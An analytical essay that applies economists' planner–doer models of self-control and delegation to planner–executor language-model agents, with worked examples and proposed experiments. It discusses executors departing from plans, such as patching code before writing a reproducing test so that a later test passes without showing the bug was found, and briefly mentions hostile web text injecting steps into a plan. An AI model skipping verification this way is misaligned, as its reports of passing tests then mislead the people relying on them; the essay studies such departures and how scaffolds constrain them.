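# Planner–doer models of self-control applied to planner–executor language-model agents

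## How planner–executor agents work, and why economists' models of self-control might describe them

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task on a computer, such as repairing software or booking a flight, through a series of actions. Many agents split the work between a planner, which writes a list of steps, and an executor, which acts on the list. Executors do not always follow the list, and economists have a theory of a similar problem in people who make plans to save or diet and then abandon them. Whether the theory applies to these agents depends partly on how they work, which varies widely between designs.

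### Model calls, scaffolds and the ReAct loop

A model call is one request to a language model, which takes in text and returns text. Developers measure the text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The context window is the most text a model can take in during one call. Anthropic's current main models run with a window of 1 million tokens, according to *Model configuration*, a reference page for the company's coding agent Claude Code.

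A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) points out that the commercial interfaces are stateless, so a developer who wants the model to continue a piece of work must resend the whole history. An agent's "memory" of its plan is text that a program put into the current call.

That program is the scaffold, ordinary code around the model that determines which call runs next, what text the call receives and which tools are available. A tool is software that the scaffold can run at the model's request, such as a search engine, a file editor or a command line. The model only writes the request, in an agreed format. The scaffold then runs the tool and includes the result in the next call.

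The most common way to string such calls together is the ReAct loop, introduced in the paper *ReAct* (2022). The model writes some brief reasoning and a request for one action, receives the result, and repeats the process. LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2024), a post from a company that makes agent-building software, gives a simple example. The model writes that it should look up the score of a game, calls the search tool, receives the answer 24–21, and continues reasoning with that result.

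The loop is simple, but it gets expensive because each call resends the fixed part of the prompt and the records of all earlier steps. If the fixed part has F tokens and each step adds r tokens of reasoning, action and result, then k steps use kF + rk(k − 1)/2 input tokens in total. With 20 steps, 1,000 fixed tokens and 500 tokens per step, that is 115,000 tokens, of which 95,000 are records of earlier steps. Much of the early interest in separating planning from execution came from this expense.

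### A plan inside the prompt

The least ambitious arrangement keeps the loop and adds a plan to its standing instructions, the system prompt. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied SWE-agent, a scaffold for agents that repair faults reported on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its prompt sets out four phases:

- Navigate: search and read files until the relevant code turns up.
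- Reproduce the bug: write a test that fails on the faulty code.
- Patch: edit the code.
- Validate: run that test again, along with new ones.

Suppose an agent working under this plan departs from it once. It opens the right file, finds a line that looks wrong, edits it, and only then writes its first test. All four phases occur, but the patch comes before the reproduction. The plan puts reproduction before the patch because a test that fails on the unpatched code is evidence that the agent has found the reported bug. A test first run after the patch will probably pass, but it would also pass if it had nothing to do with the bug.

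In this arrangement, one model does every step with the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. Every call receives the plan, the bug report and the record so far, and no second party can stop the model. Liu and colleagues call the plan advisory because the scaffold runs an edit whether or not a test exists.

Strictly speaking, SWE-agent has no planner either, since its developers wrote the plan. A model call acts as the planner only if the first call of the loop writes the plan, and then planner and executor share both weights and context. This limits the analogy with a divided self, because a large body of evidence on departures from plans, the 21,120 runs that Liu and colleagues examined, comes from agents with a plan of this kind.

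### A plan written once

ReWOO, short for "reasoning without observation", separates planning from execution much more sharply. Its planner writes the whole plan before any tool returns a result, using placeholders for the missing information. LangChain illustrates this with a question about the quarterbacks of the two Super Bowl teams. The first line of the plan searches for the teams and stores the answer as E1. Later lines ask for the quarterback of each team in E1, and the last ones look up the players' statistics. Components that Xu and colleagues call workers run these lines. A final model call, the solver, then writes the answer from the question, the plan and all the evidence. On the figures above, the planner and solver together would take in roughly 12,000 tokens instead of 115,000, plus whatever the workers use. NVIDIA's toolkit for building agents includes a ready-made version,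 and NVIDIA's *ReWOO Agent* describes its purpose as reducing token consumption.

Information is far more divided here than in a ReAct loop. The planner receives the question and a few worked examples but no results. Each worker receives its own line of the plan, with earlier results filled in. Neither can interrupt the other, so every step runs even if the first search returns nothing. The solver provides the only check, and Xu and colleagues found that instructing it to use the evidence "with caution" improved the answers.

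Many executors are not language models. A Wikipedia search, for example, can fail, but it cannot change the order of the steps, so only an executor with some latitude can meaningfully depart from the plan. In a common design, shown in the prompts in *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), the planner is told to list subtasks without carrying any of them out, and the executor then receives the question, some context and a single subtask. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) describe executors ranging from a plain program that calls functions, to a small language model, to a full ReAct agent working on one step of the plan.

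If the executor is a ReAct agent, the early patch becomes possible again, because the executor can use its editor on the wrong file during the "reproduce the bug" step. The scaffold can prevent this. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that it grant only the tools the current step needs, so that an executor adding up a total has a calculator but no access to email. In bug fixing, writing a test also takes an editor, so the scaffold would have to restrict which files the executor can change.

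The planner and executor may or may not share weights. Xu and colleagues first used GPT-3.5 as the planner, then trained a much smaller 7-billion-parameter model to plan, using about 2,000 plans that GPT-3.5 had written. In Claude Code's current `opusplan` setting, by contrast, the larger model, Opus, plans and the cheaper Sonnet carries out the work. On Anthropic's own interface, these are now Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. In plan mode, Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves a plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

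### A cycle with a re-planner

A fixed plan is a poor fit for tasks where the agent learns as it goes, so the third arrangement adds re-planning, the revision of the remaining steps after execution has begun. CloudWeGo's *Plan-Execute Agent*, part of the documentation for the open-source agent framework Eino, describes the cycle. The planner writes a list of steps into a shared store. The executor reads the list and the results so far, takes the first unfinished step as its goal, calls tools until it has finished the step, and stores the result. The re-planner then reads the results and either writes a new list of remaining steps or writes the final answer and ends the task.

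The re-planner has most of the control because only it can change the list or declare the job done. The executor can make up to 20 model calls within its step by default, and the re-planner relies on the results. The scaffold limits every role, and in the sample program it allows ten rounds. That program also uses the same model, GPT-4o, for all three roles, so any difference between planner and executor must come from their prompts, inputs and tools.

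The bug-fixing example is harder to score in a cycle like this because the plan can change to match what the executor did. If the executor patches the code during the step meant for reproduction, the re-planner reads that a patch exists and may either require the missing test or drop reproduction and go straight to validation. Anyone counting departures has to choose which version of the plan to compare the executor's actions with.

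In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a web-browsing agent that re-plans after every action. If the task is to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project, the first plan can only contain a step such as "identify the top contributor". Once the executor has opened the contributors page, the next plan can include the contributor's name. The researchers trained separate copies of the same model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, as the planner and the executor, so the two have different weights. They concede that planning this often is slow, and suggest that the executor might decide when it needs a new plan, which the other designs don't let it do.

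### Why developers split the work

LangChain claims that separate planning has three benefits. The agent runs faster because it does not consult the large model after each action, it costs less because smaller models can execute the steps, and it does better work because the planner has to reason explicitly about all the steps at once. Anthropic's stated reason for `opusplan` is close to the first two, since it uses Opus to plan for its reasoning and Sonnet to execute for its efficiency. Del Rosario and colleagues repeat LangChain's claims but rely largely on LangChain as their source, so their paper should not count as independent support. They also argue that separate planning improves security, because hostile text on a web page cannot insert a new step into a plan that the agent fixed before reading the page.

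These are developers' claims about their own designs, and the evidence for them is uneven. The evidence on token use seems fairly good. Across six public benchmarks, Xu and colleagues found that ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than a ReAct loop and was 4.4 percentage points more accurate, but I would not rely on the accuracy figure.

The questions needed only a few steps each, and on TriviaQA, one of the six benchmarks, the model with no tools or plan scored 80.6%, compared with 66.6% for ReWOO and 59.4% for ReAct. The saving also depends on writing the plan only once. Plan-and-Act loses it by calling a large planner after every action.

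The claim about better reasoning holds only if the planner is trained. Erdogan and colleagues tested their agents on 165 web tasks. An executor trained to work without a planner completed 36.97% of them. A trained executor completed 23.63% when paired with an untrained planner, and 43.63% when the planner had been trained on thousands of synthetic plans. They think the untrained planner had no grounding in these websites, so it wrote poor plans that confused the executor. An executor that ignored some of those plans might well have done better.

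### Self-control, and three explanations of one departure

The economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin modelled a person as a planner, who cares about the person's whole life, and a series of doers, each of whom controls what the person does in one period and cares only about that period. The planner in their model cannot act directly. It can only change what the doers want or restrict what they can choose, and both methods have drawbacks.

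Planner–doer models are an attractive way to describe planner–executor agents because both separate the part that plans for the long term from the part that acts on what is in front of it. Liu and colleagues describe each of an agent's actions as depending mainly on the current context and recent tool results. But this similarity is only structural. Thaler and Shefrin's doer also has preferences that conflict with the planner's, and an agent's architecture cannot show that its executor does.

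The early patch shows the difficulty, because at least three explanations fit it. First, the executor may be short-sighted. A patch brings the task visibly closer to its end, while a test that reproduces the bug takes several steps now and helps only later, if at all. Second, the executor may have better information than the planner. The planner wrote the plan before seeing the code, and once the executor opens the file, the fault may be so plain that the test would be a waste of effort. Third, the executor may have made an error. The plan may lie far back in a long context, or training may have left the model with a habit of editing straight after reading. In either case, the executor patches early without having any aim that conflicts with the plan.

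An executor might depart from its plan because it is short-sighted, because it has better information, or because it makes errors. A single run cannot separate these explanations, but patterns over many runs might. If the executor is short-sighted, departures would be concentrated on steps that take effort now and bring benefits later, even where skipping the step hurts the result. If it has better information, departures would occur where it has learned something relevant, and they should tend to help. If it is making errors, departures should track things like the length of the context or how much the plan differs from what the model was trained on.

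The second test is to re-plan. If executors depart from the plan because they have new information, a planner given the same information should revise the plan in the same direction, and the disagreement should shrink. A researcher could also vary enforcement, meaning anything that makes departures rarer, from a reminder in the prompt to a scaffold that permits only the planned step. If the executor is short-sighted and the plan is good, enforcement should improve the result, though with some downside. If the executor is well informed and the plan is bad, enforcement should make the result worse. If the executor merely forgets the plan, a simple reminder should fix most of the problem.

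## First view: the executor is a short-sighted doer

Thaler and Shefrin devised their planner–doer model to explain why people restrict their own choices. In standard consumer theory, nobody can gain by doing so. But people join Christmas clubs, a kind of savings account that for many years paid no interest. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) attribute the clubs' popularity to their value for self-control. In an article for Chicago Booth, Thaler gives the example of his dinner guests, who were happy to see a bowl of cashews removed because they worried that they would eat too many.

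If the planner–doer model also describes agents, an executor that patches the code before reproducing the bug is like a guest eating the cashews, and a scaffold that withholds the file editor is like a host who takes the bowl away. How closely they match depends on the details of the planner–doer model.

### Strotz's series of selves

The 1978 paper, an early version of Thaler and Shefrin's 1981 article, starts from a model by the economist Robert Strotz. In it, a person has a fixed stock of some resource and decides at the outset how much to consume at each date. The person gives less weight to consumption that is further away, always measuring from the current date, so the preferred plan may change as time passes.

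Suppose the person can have a reward of 10 on day 10 or a reward of 15 on day 12, and divides each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On day 0 the rewards are worth 0.91 and 1.15, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. On day 10 they are worth 10 and 5, and the person takes the smaller one. The preference reverses after day 7, although nothing unexpected has happened. Strotz showed that people avoid such reversals only if they discount exponentially, by the same proportion for each day of delay. At a discount of 10% a day, the larger reward would always be worth about a fifth more than the smaller one.

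Someone who foresees the reversal may precommit, as Ulysses did when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. Shefrin and Thaler thought Strotz's model could not fully justify precommitting. They imagined a man who at 3 p.m. prefers fish for dinner but by dinner time prefers meat. If he shops at 3 p.m. and knows his preference will change, buying fish makes sense only if he has some reason to think his afternoon preference is the right one. A diner who always orders too much when hungry has such a reason, and would do well to phone in the order earlier.

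Likewise, holding an agent's executor to its plan is useful only if the plan is better than what the executor would do otherwise. It may not be better, as in Erdogan and colleagues' web tests, where an untrained planner made its executor worse.

Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns dividing up the income from an estate. Each cares to some degree about the others, but nobody is in charge of the whole sequence. Shefrin and Thaler made each brother completely selfish and added someone with an interest in all of them. They also changed when the conflict occurs. In Strotz's model, a person disagrees with a later self and would write a new plan on reaching the later date, which matters for agents that re-plan. In Shefrin and Thaler's model, a person has two sets of preferences at once and can break a plan while knowing it is good.

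### One economic planner and many doers

In the Thaler–Shefrin model, a person who lives for T periods consists of T doers and one economic planner. Doer t chooses consumption c_t in period t and receives utility Z_t(c_t). More consumption always raises Z_t, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The economic planner's utility, V(Z_1, ..., Z_T), depends on the utilities of all the doers.

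The doers share a budget. If Y is the person's lifetime income, and the interest rate is zero for simplicity, then

c_1 + c_2 + ... + c_T ≤ Y.

An economic planner with direct control would choose the consumption levels that make V as large as possible within this budget. But the doers control consumption, and the person can borrow against future income, so an unrestrained first doer borrows against all of it, consumes Y, and leaves nothing for later doers. Shefrin and Thaler chose this extreme case because it is simple. Their argument requires only that doers value current consumption more, relative to later consumption, than the economic planner does.

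The economic planner can restrict a doer with a rule, such as an annuity that fixes consumption in every period or a refusal to borrow. It can also change what the doer wants. Shefrin and Thaler represent this change with a number, θ_t, which they suggest thinking of as guilt. When θ_t is zero, the doer is unrestrained. As θ_t rises, the doer enjoys each unit of consumption less, until it prefers to stop before it has spent everything.

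Guilt makes the doer spend less, but it also makes the doer worse off. The economic planner cares about the doer, so it raises θ_t only until the loss to doer t equals the gain to later doers, who have more money left and need less guilt. A rule such as an annuity avoids this loss because θ_t can stay at zero and the doer can enjoy what it gets.

Shefrin and Thaler give two reasons for relying on guilt instead of strict rules. Strict rules tend to need outside help, which may be expensive, and uncertainty makes it hard to list in advance all the exceptions a rule will need. The second problem is more serious if whoever carries out the plan knows something the planner did not, which is the rival explanation for why an executor departs from the plan.

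### The bank and its loan officer

Shefrin and Thaler support the model by comparing a person with a firm. The owner of a small bank decides on loans using a credit-scoring program and a personal interview, which takes longer but reveals things that a form misses. If the owner hires a loan officer who is just as good at judging applicants, it may become profitable to abolish the interviews, because the officer doesn't keep the profits and might become careless, lazy or dishonest. The change in incentives alone can make a rule better than discretion.

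Many planner–executor agents don't satisfy the assumption of equal skill. A developer might restrict a cheaper, less capable executor, such as Sonnet under Claude Code's `opusplan` setting, simply because it makes more mistakes. So restrictions on an executor are weak evidence that it is short-sighted.

The owner can give the loan officer something between a strict rule and full discretion. The officer might decide only the cases whose credit scores fall in a middle band, or everything except loans to friends and relatives. The owner can also re-check a random sample of interviews, tie the officer's salary to the loan department's profits, or appeal to the officer's loyalty. Shefrin and Thaler find much the same methods in private life. Members of Weight Watchers monitor themselves by weighing their food and their bodies. A drinker can change the incentives by taking Antabuse, a drug that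 makes alcohol immediately sickening, and a dieter can remove the opportunity to eat by keeping the refrigerator empty.

Firms and people differ in how easily they can measure results. An army cannot run a platoon as a profit centre, so Shefrin and Thaler expect armies and other non-profit organisations to rely on rules and monitor compliance. By the same reasoning, a developer has less need to enforce the steps of a plan when a good test suite can check the finished work, as in much bug fixing. A market analysis is harder to check, so the developer has more reason to enforce the steps when an agent writes one.

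They also advise that a rule be simple and have either no exceptions or very well-defined ones, because a doer who has to decide whether the rule applies can decide that it doesn't. "Write a failing test before editing the source" meets this standard. Adding "unless the fault is obvious" would leave the decision to the executor at the moment when a fault is most likely to look obvious.

### Putting a price on temptation

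The 1981 model explained little about why some spending is harder to resist than other spending. Shefrin (2020), in *Unfinished business*, describes temptation and mental accounting as work the model left undone. Shefrin and Thaler (1988), in *The Behavioral Life-Cycle Hypothesis*, took up that work by dividing a household's wealth into three mental accounts: current income, current assets and future income. They assumed the temptation to spend is greatest for current income and least for future income. A household might then spend a bonus but leave an equal gain in its pension alone, even though standard theory treats the two sums as interchangeable.

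They also came to treat θ as willpower, which takes effort. In *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models* (Shefrin, 2025), the effort needed to hold spending to a given level rises with the amount in the account. People lose utility when they first draw on a new account, however little they withdraw, so those who dip into their savings tend to take out a lump sum instead of a dollar or two. The chapter's explicit formulas came later than the 1981 and 1988 papers, which did not specify particular ones.

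*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) gives a more general version that also applies to choices other than saving. Its economic planner, called the long-run self, has the same preferences as the doers about the current period. The only difference is that the doers ignore the future. In each period the economic planner first chooses how much self-control to exert, which changes the doer's preferences but reduces utility. The doer then takes whichever action it now likes best. The economic planner cannot exert self-control once for all periods, so it has to do so again in the next period and lose utility again.

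In most of Fudenberg and Levine's applications, the cost of self-control depends only on the best immediate payoff available and the immediate payoff from the action taken. The difference between them is the temptation. The simplest assumption is a linear cost, so resisting a temptation of size x costs γx. In some settings they prefer a convex cost, where doubling the temptation more than doubles the cost of resisting it.

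They also prove that their game between selves has the same solution as an ordinary decision problem, in which one decision-maker maximises long-run utility minus the cost of self-control. Embrey (2019), in *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling*, finds more generally that the rational choices in several families of dual-self model, including Thaler and Shefrin's, are formally equivalent to those of some single-self model. I think this makes it hard to infer a divided self from an agent's behaviour. Whether an agent uses separate planner and executor calls or a single ReAct loop with the plan in its prompt is not evidence for or against the theory.

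The evidence from people is decent but not overwhelming. Shefrin and Thaler predicted that people whose employers put them in a pension plan would not cut their other saving by the full amount of the pension contributions. They cite a 1974 study by Munnell, which found that households with a pension saved about as much in other ways as households without one. But this may be because keen savers seek out employers with pensions. Shefrin and Thaler also admit that standard theory makes no clear prediction to compare with theirs.

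An experiment by Shiv and Fedorikhin, which Fudenberg and Levine discuss, is more direct. The subjects memorised a number and then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. When the desserts were on the table, 63% of those remembering seven digits chose the cake, compared with 41% of those remembering two. When the experimenters showed photographs instead, the figures were 45% and 42%. Fudenberg and Levine's explanation is that memory and self-control draw on the same mental resources, so remembering more digits makes restraint more difficult.

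### A worked example: patch or test

Suppose an executor call chooses between patching now and writing a test first. With invented numbers, patching now is worth 10 to the doer and nothing later, while testing first is worth 6 now and 7 later. The doer counts only the immediate benefit, so it compares 10 with 6 and prefers to patch. The economic planner also counts the later benefit, so it compares 10 with 13 and prefers the test.

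The temptation is 10 − 6 = 4. At a linear cost of c per unit, making the doer write the test is worth 13 − 4c, which exceeds the 10 from letting it patch only if c is below 0.75. If c is higher, the economic planner lets the doer patch, although it would prefer the test if self-control had no cost. A departure may therefore occur because the cost of control outweighed the benefit, rather than because control failed.

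Now suppose the cost is 0.125 times the square of the total temptation resisted in a period, and the executor faces two such choices in the same period:

| Choices on which the economic planner enforces the test | Value before the cost | Temptation resisted | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| One | 23 | 4 | 2 | 21 |
| Both | 26 | 8 | 8 | 18 |

The best policy is to enforce only one of the two tests, even though the two choices are identical. If the choices came in separate periods, each test would be worth 11 after subtracting 2 for enforcement, compared with 10 for patching, so the economic planner would enforce both.

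Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, regard this as a defect in their earlier model. Two decisions a moment apart should be much like two simultaneous ones, but in the earlier model the result depends on where the modeller draws the line between periods. They repair the model by adding a stock of mental resources that self-control depletes and that recovers over time. They also have the doers give some weight to the future.

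The repair is harder to justify for an executor, which has no memory of its own between calls. Any depleted resource would have to appear in the text or in a budget that the scaffold tracks, so it may be reasonable to treat each call as a separate period. If so, an executor that chooses one action per call should follow the plan more often than one that chooses several at once. This difference alone would be weak evidence of short-sightedness, because an executor that merely makes errors might also do better when it chooses one action at a time.

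### Mapping the model onto an agent

The rest of the model has counterparts in an agent, but each one needs an assumption.

| In the economic model | In a planner–executor agent | What the mapping assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Doer t | One executor call | The call has an objective, and the objective stops at the current step |
| Immediate utility Z_t | Visible progress, or freedom to use steps and tokens | Someone can say which of these it is before looking at the results |
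| Economic planner with utility V | The planner call, or the developer behind it | The plan reflects the value of the whole task |
| Shared budget Y | The limit on steps or tokens for the run | What one call uses, later calls cannot |
| Rules | Tool permissions and checks that block an action | The scaffold can tell when the rule applies |
| Changed incentives θ | Reminders in the prompt, or penalties in training | They alter the executor's objective instead of just supplying information |
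| Monitoring | Tests, logs, or a re-planner that reads the results | The monitor can recognise a harmful departure |

This view depends mostly on its first assumption, that the executor prefers its own step to the rest of the task. Such a preference is much less clear in an executor call than a dinner guest's desire for cashews. If the developer trained the executor with a reward for finishing whole tasks, one might expect it to have roughly the same aim as the plan. If it learned by imitating single actions, it might pick up short-sighted habits without any aim behind them. Experiments are needed to find out whether executors have short-sighted aims. For people, Fudenberg and Levine cite brain scans that associate impulsive and planned choices with different areas. Nothing comparable separates the roles in CloudWeGo's sample agent, which all share one model.

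In some designs, the agent's planner is also a poor match for the economic planner, which is present in every period and can add guilt whenever a doer needs it. ReWOO's planner writes its plan and then does nothing more. The scaffold exercises whatever control remains, following its code without evaluating the plan. The re-planner in the cyclical designs is closer to the economic planner.

A less obvious difficulty is that the doer's payoff is unclear. In the savings model the doer enjoys spending, so a short-sighted executor should use too many steps early on, perhaps by reading file after file. The early patch shows a different kind of short-sightedness, in which the executor skips work and uses fewer steps than the plan allows. Both accounts are plausible, but a theory that can explain both too much and too little early effort doesn't predict much, so anyone testing it has to choose the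 doer's payoff first.

### What the model predicts

These predictions are derived from a model that economists developed to describe people. Embrey's review lists applications to saving, procrastination, addiction, health decisions and several other subjects, but none to software agents. Properly fitting the model to agent traces, the records of what an agent did at each step, would require estimating the payoffs and the cost of self-control. It would also require a measure of temptation that is independent of the executor's departures from the plan. Otherwise the researcher could call any skipped step tempting to skip, and the model would fit every trace.

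The main prediction is that departures rise with temptation. If the planned action gives up T now and brings L later, then with a linear cost the economic planner enforces it only when L is greater than (1 + c)T. In the example, this means 7 > 4(1 + c), which again gives the threshold of 0.75. To check this prediction, a researcher could use the same bugs but make the reproducing test more laborious to write, for instance by requiring more set-up, without changing how useful it is later. A short-sighted executor should then skip the test more often. If L is less than T, however, skipping the test is the right decision even for the economic planner, so there is no self-control problem to study.

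If the doer enjoys using the budget, early calls should overspend it. In Fudenberg and Levine's savings model with logarithmic utility and a linear self-control cost with coefficient γ, a person saves a share δ/(1 + γ(1 − δ)) of the remaining wealth each period, where δ is the weight on the next period relative to the current one. With δ at 0.9, a person with no self-control cost spends 10% of the total in the first period. This rises to 18% when γ is 1 and to 40% when γ is 5. At these rates, an agent with 100 steps would use 10 in its first phase with no self-control cost and 40 when γ is 5. The model has no final period, so these numbers are only a rough guide to a run with a fixed limit.

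Using a large share of the budget early would be weak evidence by itself that the executor is short-sighted. An agent in an unfamiliar repository ought to read a lot at the start, because everything it does later depends on what it finds. The early use has to be excessive relative to a reasonable benchmark, such as the allocation that gives the best results over many runs of the same task.

Fudenberg and Levine's pocket-money example suggests a sharper test. A person withdraws cash at a bank, where there is nothing to buy, and later spends it at a nightclub. The economic planner can withdraw exactly the right amount, so the doer needs no restraint. But if the person unexpectedly receives a little more cash at the nightclub, they spend all of it. The same sum paid into the bank account would hardly affect that night's spending.

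A cap on the calls allowed in each step, like the one on CloudWeGo's executor, works like pocket money. Suppose the scaffold returned unused calls to a common pool. A short-sighted executor that received five extra calls in the middle of a step should use them all immediately. If the scaffold instead added those five calls to the pool between steps, they should make little difference to the next step. An executor that simply forgets its plan would have no obvious reason to treat the two cases differently.

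The third prediction, that enforcement has greater drawbacks when the executor gives up more, holds only for some kinds of enforcement. It follows directly if enforcement works by changing the doer's incentives, as guilt does. A prompt strong enough to make an executor write a short test might fail to make it write a long one, and stronger wording might cause other problems, such as rigid behaviour on other steps. The prediction does not follow for a strict rule, which leaves θ at zero. Shefrin and Thaler thought physical restraint impractical for most people because it was expensive. For an agent, a hard block often takes only a few lines of code. Its main drawback is then lost flexibility, which depends on how often the plan is wrong and should hardly depend on how tempting the blocked action was.

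The convex version also predicts that adding an option can change the planner's choice even if nobody takes that option, which I think is its most distinctive prediction. We can see this by adding a compromise to the worked example, a quick partial test worth 8 now and 4 later. If the executor can choose only between the full test and the partial one, the full test has a temptation of 2 and a net value of 13 − 0.5 = 12.5, compared with 12 for the partial test, so the economic planner enforces the full test. If the executor can also patch immediately, the full test has a temptation of 4 and its net value drops to 11, while the partial test has a temptation of 2 and drops to 11.5. Patching is still worth only 10, so the planner now enforces the partial test.

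Fudenberg and Levine show the same pattern with broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream. The pattern cannot occur with a linear cost, because making patching available would then change the value of the two tests by the same amount. A researcher could look for it by making the editor available in only some runs. An extra tool might also confuse an executor, but there is no particular reason for confusion to push it towards the compromise.

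In the cake experiment, a heavier memory load led to more temptation and less restraint. Similarly, an executor with a long context might depart from the plan more often, especially when the planned step is laborious. But an executor that has lost track of the plan would also depart more often in a long context. The evidence would favour short-sightedness only if the departures were concentrated on steps where departing is tempting, so a study that reports only the overall rate of departures against context length cannot separate the two explanations.

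### Fast and slow without a conflict

Psychologists often describe human thinking as two systems, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. Shefrin's 2025 chapter identifies the slow system with the planner in the planner–doer model, and the fast one with the doers. It also assigns habits to the fast system, including useful ones such as never spending out of savings, so even in this account fast thinking can help a person keep to a plan.

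Some agent designers use the same vocabulary for a different purpose. In the Talker–Reasoner architecture, which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024, a fast component called the Talker converses with the user. A slower one, the Reasoner, plans, calls tools and stores its conclusions in a shared memory for the Talker to read. The Talker may reply before the Reasoner has finished, but this is a problem of timing and information that a faster Reasoner would reduce. Nothing in the design makes the Talker prefer an early answer to a good one. Claude Code's `opusplan` also divides the work by speed and cost, without giving the two parts conflicting aims.

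Embrey describes one such model from economics, by Cunningham (2013), in which the fast and slow systems have identical preferences but each has private information. The fast system forms a judgement, which the slow system takes into account when it acts. A person like this can make systematic mistakes without any temptation, and commitment devices would not help. The remedy would be to get the information to whichever system makes the decision.

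## Second view: the executor departs because it knows more than the planner

An executor may also depart from its plan because it has learned something the planner didn't know. Suppose a planner reads a bug report about wrong dates on invoices and writes "correct the date format in `invoice.py`". The executor opens the file and finds a comment saying that a build script generates the file from a template and overwrites any changes. If the executor follows the plan, the next build will erase the fix. If it edits the template instead, it departs from the plan but does what the planner wanted.

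Here the executor departs because it knows more, not because it is tempted, and holding it to the plan would do harm. The Thaler–Shefrin model doesn't cover this case well, because its doers know nothing that its planner doesn't. Later economists added private information to models of self-control and could then ask how much freedom a better-informed doer should have.

### What each side knows

A planner could avoid some of these mistakes by reading the files first, but some facts only appear once a tool has run. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trip to a conference. A conventional planning program decides that the traveller needs a flight, a hotel and a taxi, and language-model agents make the bookings. The program has the destination and the mode of transport, while a booking agent may also have the total budget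 and the hotel's check-in time. The researchers leave the choice of flight to the booking agent because listing every airline, departure time and layover in the plan would make the planning problem very large, and nobody can choose a flight before looking up which ones are available.

The planner also knows things that the executor doesn't. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that when a central orchestrator hands out subtasks, the agents that receive them generally cannot see the whole task. A booking agent that knows more than the planner about fares but less about the rest of the trip might therefore disrupt the trip by switching to a cheaper flight that lands after the taxi was due to leave.

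Daneshi and colleagues try to prevent this by telling each agent about later steps. They also check the state of the trip after every booking and re-plan if it conflicts with the plan. Their travel planner is a demonstration, so it is not evidence of how often an agent's own choice is better than the planned one.

### How much freedom to leave

Economists call this the delegation problem. A principal, who sets the limits, faces an informed party whose preferences may differ from hers. She cannot pay it to choose well, so she restricts what it may choose. In the formulation in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), which traces the problem to the economist Bengt Holmström, she picks a set D of permitted actions to maximise

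E[u_P(y*(x), x)],

where x is the fact that only the informed party sees, u_P is her utility, and y*(x) is the informed party's favourite action in D. If D contains one action, it is a fixed plan. If D contains every action, the informed party has full discretion. The lack of payments suits language-model agents, because a scaffold can withhold a tool from an executor during a run but has no wage to offer it.

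As an example, suppose the amount of code the executor reads before its first edit is measured on a scale from 0, the least any task calls for, to 1, the most. The executor can read amounts outside this range. Let x be the right amount for the current task, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The executor learns x when it opens the files, but the planner never does. The executor prefers to read x + b, where b is its bias towards reading, and the planner's loss is the square of the difference between the amount read and x. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) calls this kind of set-up canonical and illustrates it with a manager who knows more about an investment than headquarters does but wants to build an empire.

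The best fixed plan sets reading at 0.5, which loses 1/12 on average. With full discretion, the executor reads x + b even when that is above 1, so it always overshoots by b and loses b².

Now suppose the scaffold caps reading at 1 − b. If x is below 1 − 2b, the cap has no effect and the loss is still b². If x is higher, the executor reads exactly 1 − b. It may then read up to b too much or up to b too little, and the average squared error is b²/3. These higher values of x have probability 2b, so for b up to 1/2 the total loss is

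(1 − 2b)b² + 2b(b²/3) = b² − (4/3)b³.

| Bias b | Fixed plan | Full discretion | Discretion capped at 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The cap does better than full discretion because it binds only when the executor would otherwise read more than 1 − b. In those cases 1 − b is the right amount on average, while an unrestrained executor would always read too much. The cap does better than the fixed plan because the executor can still use what it knows when less reading is needed. With a bias of 0.4, full discretion is almost twice as bad as the fixed plan, but capped discretion is still slightly better than the fixed plan. At a bias of 0.5, the cap always binds, which makes it the same as the fixed plan.

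An executor with the opposite bias, which tends to stop reading and patch early, needs a minimum of b instead of a maximum of 1 − b, and the losses are the same.

Discretion has less advantage when the planner knows more. If the planner looked at the repository first and narrowed x to a range half as wide, the best fixed plan would lose only 0.021. With a bias of 0.2, the best cap would lose 0.019, so there would be little reason to prefer the cap.

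The calculation also assumes that whoever sets the cap knows the bias and how likely each value of x is. *Delegation without Priors* drops the second assumption and lets the principal choose the permitted set at random. A developer who can run the same agent hundreds of times could probably just try several caps.

### Commitment against flexibility

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) applies this reasoning to a person who is tempted to overspend. The person has an income y, spends c now and leaves k for later. Before spending, the person learns θ, which measures how valuable it is to spend now. An urgent dental bill, for example, would mean a high θ. Nobody else can observe θ.

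The doer maximises θU(c) + βW(k), where U and W are the utilities of spending now and later, and β is between 0 and 1. The economic planner maximises the average of θU(c) + W(k). The two agree about the dental bill, but the doer gives too little weight to the future, and 1 − β measures the strength of the temptation. Before anyone knows θ, the economic planner must decide which combinations of c and k to permit.

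The planner would permit every combination of consumption and saving if there were no temptation, and only one if it knew θ in advance. Amador and colleagues find that when there is both temptation and uncertainty about θ, the best policy for many distributions of θ is a minimum level of saving, with complete freedom above it.

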